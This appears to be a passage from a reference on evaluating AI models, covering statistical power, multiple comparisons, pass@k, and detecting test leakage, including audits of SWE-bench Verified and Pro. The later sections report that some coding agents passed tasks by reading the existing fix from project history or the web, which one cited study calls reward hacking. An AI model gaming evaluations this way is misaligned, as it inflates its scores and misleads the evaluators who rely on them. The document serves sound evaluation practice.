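### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Miller's formula for the number of items is

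n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- δ is the smallest true difference worth detecting, for example 0.03 for 3 points.
- z_{α/2} sets the rate of false alarms. It is 1.96 for 5%.
- z_β sets the rate of misses. It is 0.84 if the evaluator accepts a 20% chance of missing a true difference of δ, which is 80% power.
- ω² is the variance, from item to item, of the true gap between the models' chances of success. It would be zero if A were better than B by the same amount on every item.
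- σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of each model's score on repeated trials of the same item, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials.

When each item is scored right or wrong and run once, the second bracket equals the share of items on which the models disagree, minus δ². A and B disagreed on 14% of items. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power between models that disagree this often takes 2.8² × (0.14 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 1,200 items. Detecting a 1.5-point difference takes about 4,900.

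The number of items needed depends heavily on the disagreement rate, which has to come from a pilot run or from earlier item-level results for similar models. If the models disagreed on only 3.6% of items, about 300 items would be enough to detect a 3-point difference.

Miller's example for a 3-point difference gives 969 items, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The example has an arithmetic slip, because a correlation of 0.5 makes ω² equal to 1/12, not the paper's 1/9, which lowers the result to 727 items. But it also leaves out randomness in the models' answers, so 1,000 is still a sensible minimum for gaps of about 3 points.

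General-purpose power calculators can mislead here. Kotawala compared five tools and formulas on a pair of models scoring 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3. The correct answer was 1,028 items. Three of the five give a figure of 736 for each of two independent groups, and a user who then multiplies by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing gets 515, half the number needed. (Kotawala also describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but it is paired.)

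When the benchmark already exists, the evaluator can turn the formula round to find the smallest difference it can reliably detect:

δ = 2.8 × √( disagreement rate / n ), approximately

For 500 items and 14% disagreement, that is 4.7 points. Finding a significant difference between A and B was therefore somewhat lucky, because if A's true lead is 4 points, a test of this size would detect it only about two times in three. A test that is too small also exaggerates the differences it finds. No gap under 3.3 points can be significant in this example, so if A's true lead were 2 points, every significant result in A's favour would overstate it.

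### Benchmarks with 30 to 200 items

At the same disagreement rate, a comparison with 200 items can reliably detect a gap of about 7 points, and one with 100 items a gap of about 10. With 30 items, the models would disagree on about four. Even if A were right on all four, the result could still be chance, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The smallest result that reaches the 5% level on McNemar's test is six disagreements, all in the same direction, which is a gap of 20 points on 30 items.

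*PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item benchmark in twelve languages, publishes this calculation with its leaderboard. Its top five specially trained systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average. At a stricter 1% significance level, the smallest gap it can reliably detect among them is 3.6 points, but the largest gap between any two of them is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, and the paper does not rank systems by language. By its formula, if two systems disagreed on a quarter of those items, the gap between them would have to be 34 points to be reliably detected, but it can't exceed 25 points.

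Running more trials per item can make results from a small benchmark much more precise. It helps more with comparisons than with single scores, because pairing cancels part of the variation in item difficulty, which extra trials can't reduce. Suppose again that the models' chances of success vary evenly from 0% to 100% across items, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' chances. Unlimited trials would then remove 80% of the variance of the difference, compared with two thirds of the variance of a single score. With a correlation of 0.9, they would remove 95% of the variance of the difference.

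On 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, going from one trial to ten under the first of those assumptions lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from about 13 points to about 7. Wang works through HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A typical pair of models scoring around 50% needs an 11-point gap for significance if the evaluator treats the scores as independent, 8 points with either pairing or averaging over many trials, and 2 to 4 points with both. (For 80% power, multiply these by about 1.4.)

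Averaging several results per task helps most when the models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions from each run raised it to 3.5. But with only 30 items and a correlation of 0.5, no number of trials would be enough to reliably detect gaps much below 15 points.

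The usual statistics apply to small agent benchmarks once several models solve some of the tasks some of the time. Terminal-Bench, for example, has fewer than 100 tasks. Some people defend such small benchmarks because nobody can pass the tasks by guessing. Wang partly agrees, since nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem.

A small test is especially weak evidence that two models are equally good. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) warns that, for one of the comparisons it studies, "no significant difference" on 200 items establishes very little. A developer who wants to show that a compressed model works as well as the original needs an equivalence test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes the standard test, in which the developer chooses a margin in advance, say 2 points, and calls the models equivalent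 only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within that margin. If the models are equally good but disagree on 14% of items, the developer needs about 3,000 items for an 80% chance of passing. C's score is only one point below A's, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 3.4 points, so the developer could not call them equivalent.

Training methods are also harder to compare because training involves chance. On one question-answering benchmark, Wang found that models trained identically except for the random seed showed statistically significant differences more often than they would have if the seed had no effect. A significant gap between two trained models therefore doesn't show that one method is better. *PolyRoute* advises anyone claiming a gain of a few points to repeat the training with several seeds.

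### Many comparisons at once

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would show a significant difference by chance. Comparing two models on 20 benchmarks creates the same problem. If the models are equally good and the benchmarks independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one significant result.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's version is never stricter and often more lenient. It tests the smallest p-value against 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest against 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. For the three comparisons between A, B and C, the first threshold is 1.7%. A's lead over B has a p-value of 2.2% in the coin-toss calculation, so it fails. Calculated from the standard error instead,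 the p-value is 1.6%, which just passes. Because the result depends on which calculation is used, it is too close to call.

If the evaluator had planned from the start to compare only A with B, the 5% threshold would still apply. The report should therefore say which comparisons the evaluator planned before seeing the results.

Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more data. Kotawala calculates that 40 comparisons need about 2.1 times as many items as a single comparison for the same power. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, ranks 37 models, which makes 666 pairs. With 100 respondents, Holm's correction raises the smallest reliably detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Getting back to 0.28 would take nearly three times as many respondents. For a long leaderboard, the Benjamini-Hochberg method is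 a reasonable compromise. It limits the expected share of false findings among the reported differences, rather than the chance of even one false finding.

Checking results as they come in and stopping once they look significant also raises the chance of a false positive. Kotawala applied a test that stays valid no matter how often the results are checked, and found that it needed about 2.15 times as many items on MMLU-Pro. Such a test might suit a leaderboard that keeps updating.

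### Picking the best variant

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model and measures each with a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will overstate that variant's true performance by about 3 points on average. Each score is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest favours the variant that got the luckiest result. The average overstatement is 1.1 points with two variants, 2.3 with five, and 4 with 27.

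These figures assume independent errors. If all ten variants answer the same items, they share some of the luck, and the shared part doesn't favor any one of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the best of ten looks about 2 points better than it is, relative to the others. Evaluators can correct for this by testing the chosen variant again on items that weren't used to choose it, and reporting that score along with the number of variants tried. Rerunning the original items corrects for lucky answers, but not for items that happened to suit the winner.

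The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and on the usual scale a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some companies could test many unreleased variants in private and then publish only the one they preferred. For January to March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

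To see how much this could matter, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also ran a simulation, but the paper reports its result inconsistently. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

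The leaderboard's operators, Arena, replied that any provider may test variants and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. They added that the identical copies' intervals overlapped, so the scores were no evidence of a real difference. Arena's separate note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation confuses choosing a lucky variant with choosing a better one, and argues that helping providers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

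The operators are probably right about how much luck matters. The copies' intervals were roughly ±20 points, so their standard errors were about 10 points, and the best of ten such copies would score about 16 points too high. That is far less than 100 points, but enough to pass several rivals where ratings are close. Much of any larger gain would have to come from real differences between variants. Even then, a company that uses the leaderboard's own voters to pick from 27 candidates has an advantage over one that enters a single model, and the model it picks may be better only at winning votes.

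The reply is weaker on disclosure. The programmer and blogger Willison said the operators' first response skipped the most interesting point, that companies could withdraw variants without anyone seeing their scores. Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets providers test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. That reduces the bias, but if the final score pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would leave about 60% of the bias. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a provider tried.

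### One score from several attempts

When a model makes several attempts at each item, evaluators can combine them in different ways, and each way measures something different.

- The mean over trials is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits code with reliable tests, which can pick out the good attempt, and safety tests that ask what a persistent misuser could get.
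- Majority vote takes the most common answer among *k* attempts and grades only that. It works for numbers and multiple-choice answers, but not for essays or most code.
- The all-k score is the chance that every one of *k* attempts succeeds. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls it Pass-hat@k, and some papers use the name G-Pass@k.

The table gives the scores of three imaginary systems with five attempts per item. For simplicity, each item has only one possible wrong answer.

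| System | Mean | Pass@5 | Majority of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: always right on 60% of items, always wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y: 60% chance on every item | 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| Z: 40% chance on every item | 40% | 92% | 32% | 1% |

X and Y tie on the mean, but Y is far ahead on pass@5 and far behind on getting all five right. Z is much worse than X on the mean and much better on pass@5. A table that compares one company's pass@5 with another's mean can therefore rank the systems in the wrong order, and converting one measure into the other requires item-level results. X always fails the same tasks, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who ran agents five times on each task, points out that a company can work around an agent like that but can't easily plan for one that fails unpredictably.

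Pass@k is also an upper limit on the accuracy that any method of choosing among the k attempts can reach. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses the gap between pass@k and majority vote to measure how often the attempts included a correct answer that the vote missed. Calling pass@k a model's accuracy is misleading unless users will have a way to identify the correct attempt.

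The usual estimate of pass@k, which *Population-Evolve* (2025) uses, needs *n* trials per item, with *n* at least as large as *k*. If *c* of them succeeded, the item's score is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. With 3 successes in 10 trials, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting the 30% success rate into 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83%, which is too low on average.

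*Don't Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k is noisy and produces unstable rankings, particularly when there are few problems or *k* is close to the number of trials, *n*. When *k* equals *n*, one lucky success moves an item's score from 0 to 1. The paper also argues that pass@k has no simple formula for its variance. For generalized accuracy, an evaluator can largely avoid this problem by treating each item's pass@k estimate as that item's score and using the ordinary or paired formula. Running several times as many trials as *k* reduces the noise. The report should give *k*, the number of trials, the rule for combining them and preferably the mean.

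### Rankings, ties and unresolved differences

Most data can't support a strict ranking of models. Kotawala checked 40 comparisons from one version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, covering five models on four tests, to see whether each test had enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The test had too few questions in 11 comparisons, which were all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. It had enough for every larger gap. Even MMLU-Pro, with 12,000 questions, had too few for four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten. Treating its 14 subjects as clusters raises that count to six, but this isn't justified if the mix of subjects is fixed.

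Gaps between the top models on a leaderboard can be tiny. Amin (2026) reports in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that the five best coding models in data up to March 2026 were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a gap of six or seven tasks out of 500. With one attempt per task, a gap of that size could be statistically significant only if the two models' results differed on fewer than ten tasks.

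*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows a better way to report close results on its benchmark of 330 materials research problems. It gives each leading model's score, compares models with paired tests, and calls any difference that isn't significant at the 5% level "unresolved". GPT-6-Astra scored 53.7% (interval 48.9% to 58.4%), significantly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 47.6%. GPT-6-Sol, at 51.4%, was not significantly different from either.

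That pattern is normal, though it can look contradictory, and A, B and C show it too. In pairwise comparisons, A is ahead of B, while C can't be distinguished from either. Sorting the models into tied groups would hide this. Giving each model a range of possible ranks is more accurate: first or second for A, second or third for B, and first to third for C. For the same reason, Wang argues that one error bar per model can't settle every comparison on a leaderboard, and recommends that maintainers release item-level results so that anyone can test a particular pair.

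Chen and colleagues also drew new sets of 330 problems at random from their own, with repeats allowed, and ranked five of the models each time. GPT-6-Astra came first in 97% of 10,000 draws. This is a helpful measure of stability, but it is easy to read too much into it. If a model beats its nearest rival in 97% of such draws, the two-sided p-value is roughly 0.06, so GPT-6-Astra can come first that often while its lead over GPT-6-Sol remains unresolved.

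The paper is less careful when it describes its own specially trained model, which scored 55.4%, as matching GPT-6-Astra. It notes that this score lies within GPT-6-Astra's interval, but the two models should have been compared with a paired test, and a claim that they are equal would need an equivalence test.

"Unresolved" also needs a definition wherever it appears. Chen and colleagues use it to mean that a difference isn't significant, while Kotawala uses it to mean that the benchmark is too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. A's lead over B is resolved in the first sense, since its interval excludes zero, but resolving it in the second sense would take about 680 items.

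## Finding out whether test questions leaked into training

The calculations so far treat the test questions as new to the model, which is true only if none of them leaked.

### How a test leaks

Questions and answers can reach a model by several routes:

- The training data include a web page that copies or quotes the benchmark.
- The training data contain the same problem in other words or another language. MGSM, for instance, consists of translated GSM8K problems.
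- The answer appears without the question, in a forum discussion or a software project's release notes.
- An evaluator sends the items to a model that a company hosts, and the company logs them and later trains on its logs. The log normally holds only the questions, but if the evaluator also uses that company's model as a grader, the grader's prompt may include the correct answers.
- A system with access to the internet or to leftover files finds the answer while it takes the test.

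The last route leaves no trace in the training data. To detect it, the evaluator has to read the records of the test run.

### Matching text and marker strings

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. OpenAI looked for shared sequences of 13 words when it built GPT-3 and for shared strings of 50 characters when it built GPT-4. For most commercial models, only the developer can run this search.

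Text matching misses test questions that have been reworded. The baker question from the start of this reference could appear in the training data as "A florist fills 12 vases with 8 tulips each and sells 70 tulips." The arithmetic is identical, but the two texts share no long sequence. Matching can also wrongly flag a test item as leaked, for example when the item quotes a famous speech that appears on thousands of web pages.

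Some benchmark authors put a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file so that developers can discard any document containing it. Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the code. If the model succeeds, it almost certainly trained on a document containing the string, though that document may have only discussed the benchmark. The method fails when someone copies the questions without the code, or when a developer doesn't filter for it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and suggests that authors also protect their files with passwords.

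### Equivalent questions in the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much contamination text matching misses. They used Olmo 3, a language model with published training data. They searched a 1% sample of the data from its first training stage and all the data from the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions.

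The researchers converted every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar numbers. For each test item, they took the 100 closest matches from each of five training datasets. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had accepted.

They found at least one equivalent for every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. Published filters would have removed few of these pairs:

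| Filter | Share removed, CodeForces | Share removed, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (50 characters) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's (13 words) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds because MBPP includes common tasks, such as flattening a nested list, that any large collection of Python code will contain. The 76% figure for CodeForces is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues call it a lower bound, since they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some true matches. But false matches could also inflate it. With up to 500 pairs per test item, a false-match rate of only 0.3% per pair would give about three-quarters of the items at least one false match. In a hand-checked sample, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-equivalent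 pairs, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on how well the second check caught these errors.

They also found that data the Olmo team had already filtered contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

An equivalent in the training data doesn't necessarily raise the score, so the researchers also ran training experiments. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of one half, and tested it on both. (MuSR consists of reasoning problems based on short stories.)

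| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies: trained half / other half | After reworded versions: trained half / other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66% | 88% / 87% | 86–88% / 86–88% |
| ZebraLogic | 37% | 48% / 43% | 28–39% / 28–37% |
| MBPP | 46% | 63% / 49% | 55% / 54% |

Olmo 3 trained on half of MuSR, and its score rose as much on the other half. Training on texts that resembled the test items but weren't equivalent to them made little difference. The score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, didn't rise, which suggests that the model had learned to do MuSR rather than to reason better in general. This is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout. Training on reworded MBPP exercises did raise the score on another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so part of that gain may be real skill. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked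 answers used for training, and imitating its reasoning may also have helped.

In a second experiment with a lower dose, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR problems, four for each of 125 test items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than versions trained without the replacements.

The paper calls this a realistic rate, but the rate comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are widespread. The researchers found no equivalents of MuSR items in the Olmo 3 data they searched. Part of Olmo's gain also arose because the clean version fell from 57% to 51% during training. The experiment is good evidence that rewordings can add ten points, but it doesn't show how many points they have added to any commercial model's score.

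These results make detection harder. An evaluator who compares the leaked items with the rest of the benchmark will underestimate the effect if scores rise on both. Even scores on private items could be inflated if those items were written using the same method. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting scores on a related benchmark where the model performs well above chance, to see whether a gain carries over.

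### Tests based on probabilities

Outsiders can sometimes look for traces of the training data in the model itself. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and it tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. A high probability for one test question is weak evidence of a leak, because models also give high probabilities to clichés. Testers therefore usually pool many questions and compare their probabilities with those of similar text that the model has certainly not seen.

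Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models, in cases where they knew what the models had trained on. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases.

LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with a set of unseen ones. It was right in 105 of 144 cases, whereas always answering "not trained" would have been right in 96. It detected 23 of the 48 real exposures and raised a false alarm in 14 of the 96 clean cases.

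The method worked best when the unseen texts came from the same source as the suspect ones. Its false alarms included DROP and MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Both have a training part and a test part, and the model, Olmo 2, had trained on neither. The researchers think the method picked up differences in style or difficulty between the two parts.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no unseen set exists. It trains a small model to imitate the suspect texts and write new endings for them, which then serve as the unseen text. The method was right in 25 of 47 cases and detected only one of 19 real exposures. Benchmarks are too small to train the imitator well, so its endings are easy to tell from the real ones. With an imitator trained on far more text, correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

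CoDeC puts another item from the same benchmark in front of each test item. The extra example normally helps a model predict the text, but it helps less if the model has trained on the benchmark. The score is the share of items for which the extra example made the model less confident. A score above 80% counts as contaminated, below 60% as clean, and anything in between as uncertain. CoDeC was right in 71 of 144 cases, with uncertain verdicts counted as wrong. In one experiment it flagged all 32 sets of text, although the models had trained on only half of them.

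Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might improve these results. They see some value in using CoDeC to compare many models on one dataset and find outliers. Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, had consistently lower scores than models from Alibaba and Meta. But none of these companies fully discloses its training data, so outsiders can't confirm what the difference means.

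A test that finds nothing may simply have been too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest leaked share of a benchmark that a test has about an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable share = 2.49 / ( e × √m )

Here *m* is the number of test items, and *e* is the average difference between seen and unseen items on whatever the test measures, in standard deviations. The formula assumes that the comparison set of unseen items is much larger than the test set. If the two sets are the same size, the smallest detectable share is about 1.4 times as large.

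The researchers trained a very small model on 200 reading-comprehension items, with four copies of each, to see how *e* depends on the kind of leak. The table applies their results to a 500-item benchmark, with 500 unseen items for comparison.

| What leaked | Difference (*e*) | Smallest detectable share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1.01 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 | 22% |
| The same words in shuffled order | 0.44 | 36% |
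| Answers only | about 0 | none |

In the earlier example, 83 leaked questions out of 500 (17%) gave Model A a false lead of four points. By these figures, a test would probably detect that leak if A had seen exact copies, but would more likely miss it if A had seen paraphrases. Larger models may behave differently. The formula also recommended too few items at small sample sizes. In all nine settings that passed the researchers' validity check, a test of the recommended size had less than an 80% chance of detecting a leak, and reaching 80% typically took about 1.7 times as many items.

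### Recall and dates

Another check is to give the model the first half of an item and ask for the rest, or to give it only the item's name. If the model reproduces a long passage that it couldn't have guessed, it has almost certainly seen the text, though a prompt can reveal enough to make guessing possible. Failure to reproduce the passage is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because models learn from far more text than they can recite, and developers often train them not to recite it.

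Most developers state a training cutoff, the date when they stopped collecting data, so questions written after it can't have been in that data. If a model does much worse on these newer questions than on older ones of the same kind, the older ones may have leaked.

This comparison needs many questions because it can't pair answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets 240 of 300 older questions right (80%) and 70 of 100 newer ones (70%). The 95% interval for the drop runs from about 0 to 20 points. The newer questions may also just be harder. Evaluators can check this by testing an older model whose training cutoff precedes both sets, since leakage can't explain a drop in its score. Equal scores on both sets don't prove that nothing leaked, because developers sometimes add newer data in later training stages, and a "new" question may be a reworked old one.

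### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, in August 2024. It chose them from 1,699 tasks in an older benchmark, which drew on 12 public Python projects, after three software engineers had reviewed each one. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Models had seen some of the solutions in training, and many of the tests used for grading rejected correct work.

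OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for information about the test tasks. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the tests and the original fix, and had 15 turns to elicit task-specific information from the other model. Another model rated how much came out. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

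All three models could recall details of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the problem description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix for a bug in Django, a popular web framework. Its prompt had described most of what the fix should do, but GPT-5.2 also included a password check that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

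These examples show that the models' training data included some of the solutions. Those solutions may have come from the projects' public code, which contains the same fixes, rather than from the benchmark itself. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model could recall, so outsiders can't work out how much the leak raised any score.

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, but the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. One description covered a single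 bug in a mathematics library, while the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to those 138 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied it to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit didn't cover the other 362, which probably have fewer faults of this kind because o3 could solve them.

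### How faulty tests and leaked answers reinforce each other

A leaked answer helps a model more when the test is faulty. If the tests require a function name that isn't in the description, a skilled programmer will usually fail, while a model that has memorized the original fix can pass. OpenAI noticed the leak partly because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact, from Django's release notes, that version 4.1 had introduced the parameter.

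Suppose two equally skilled models each solve 334 of the 418 tasks that the audit didn't find faulty. If one of them has also memorized the fixes for half of the 82 faulty tasks, it scores 75% and the other scores 67%, an eight-point gap due entirely to memorization. This matters most near the top of the scale, where a disproportionate share of the unsolved tasks are faulty. If none of the 82 could be passed without memorization, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%.

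Leaks can also hide faulty test questions. A question that every model fails looks broken, but once one model passes it by recalling the leaked answer, it looks difficult yet fair.

### SWE-bench Pro and answers found during the test

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code, which the designers expected would deter AI companies from training on it. A separate private set came from start-ups' own software. Using its questioning method, OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

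Some of the systems found the answers during the test. Each task ran in a copy of the project that still contained its full history, including the later fix. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that in more than 12% of the runs reviewed by the benchmark company Datacurve, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passed by reading the fix in the project's history. Most other models didn't do this, so the loophole distorted comparisons as well as individual scores.

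The problem was much larger for a newer model with web access. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions. With the web and the project history closed, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and that of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, according to *Cursor研究发现编程AI在基准测试中频繁“作弊”*, a brief on the study by the Chinese news site DoNews.

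The 63% overstates how much Opus depended on looking things up. It accounts for about 55 points of the original 87.1, but closing access lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix, though it may have remembered some fixes from training.

Contamination also occurs when agents search the web to answer test questions. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels. In the mildest, the search results include a page that names the benchmark or a question's identifier. In the next, the agent finds the article the question writer worked from, which greatly narrows the search. In the worst, it finds a page with both the question and the answer.

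To close these loopholes in its own runs, the Center for AI Safety replaced each project's history with a single starting point and blocked the main addresses of GitHub, which hosts the projects. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that other copies of the benchmark may still have the flaw. The AI developer Poolside also found its own agent copying solutions from the history. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* says that fixing this revealed further tricks, some of which no change to the benchmark could prevent. An evaluator should therefore also read the transcripts of successful runs, or at least a random sample, and report how many involved looking up a solution. If the task doesn't need the internet, turning off access is simpler than blocking particular sites.

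OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, using an automated filter that picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspicious task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Unlike the earlier 59.4%, these percentages refer to the whole public benchmark, though they leave out any faults that the filter missed.

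Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. Other tests checked so little that incomplete work could pass, and the engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, leaked answers or lucky guesses.

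By July 2026, OpenAI had retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, this time without naming a replacement. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already replaced the benchmark in its coding index in mid-June because some models were copying fixes. It switched to DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark. After the switch, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so copying may explain only part of the change.

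### What to report when no check finds anything

Reporting only "we found no evidence of contamination" is close to useless because, as Shihab and colleagues point out, the reader can't tell whether the benchmark is clean or the check was too weak. The report should describe the check and what it could have found. The numbers below are examples.

| Check that found nothing | What the report can say |
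|---|---|
| Developer's search of all training data for 13-word matches | "No item shares 13 consecutive words with our training data. This search misses most rewordings and translations." |
| Web search for 100 randomly chosen items | "We found no public copies of these 100 items. Up to about 4% of the full set could still have copies that our search would find." |
| Probability test with 500 test items and 500 unseen ones | "If the model had seen exact copies of 16% of the items, we would have had about an 80% chance of detecting it. We can't rule out smaller leaks, rewordings or leaked answers." |
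| Requests to complete items from memory | "The model recited none of the 500 items in five attempts each. It may still have trained on them." |
| Review of all successful runs, with internet access off | "We found no case in which the system looked up an answer." |

The 4% in the second row is the upper end of the Wilson interval for 0 out of 100. The 16% in the third row comes from one very small model, so an evaluator should measure the test's power on the model being evaluated. That requires some items the model is known to have seen and some it is known not to have seen, and outsiders rarely have both for a commercial model. An evaluator without both should report that the test's power is unknown.

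None of these results justifies calling a benchmark "uncontaminated". A developer that knows its own training data can come closest to justifying that claim by reporting which data it searched and how. An evaluator who ran no checks should say so in the report.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that every coding leaderboard publish its leakage checks, its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score needs its own error bar because it rests on fewer items. Every model should be scored on the same subset, and whoever chooses it should not look at which models gain. For example, removing only the tasks that one company's model failed would favour that company.

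## Building and guarding a private test set

Because checks for leaked questions miss so much, an evaluator who can write new questions should keep some of them secret from the start. Publishing a comparable set lets outsiders see what the secret questions are like. It also helps the evaluator spot possible leaks, since a model that does much better on the public questions than on the secret ones may have trained on the public set.

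### Writing and splitting the items

1. Write all the items as one pool, with the same writers and instructions throughout.
2. Check every item before anyone knows which part it will go to. A second expert should solve each one without seeing the answer, and the owner should correct or discard the faulty ones.
3. Sort the items by topic and difficulty.
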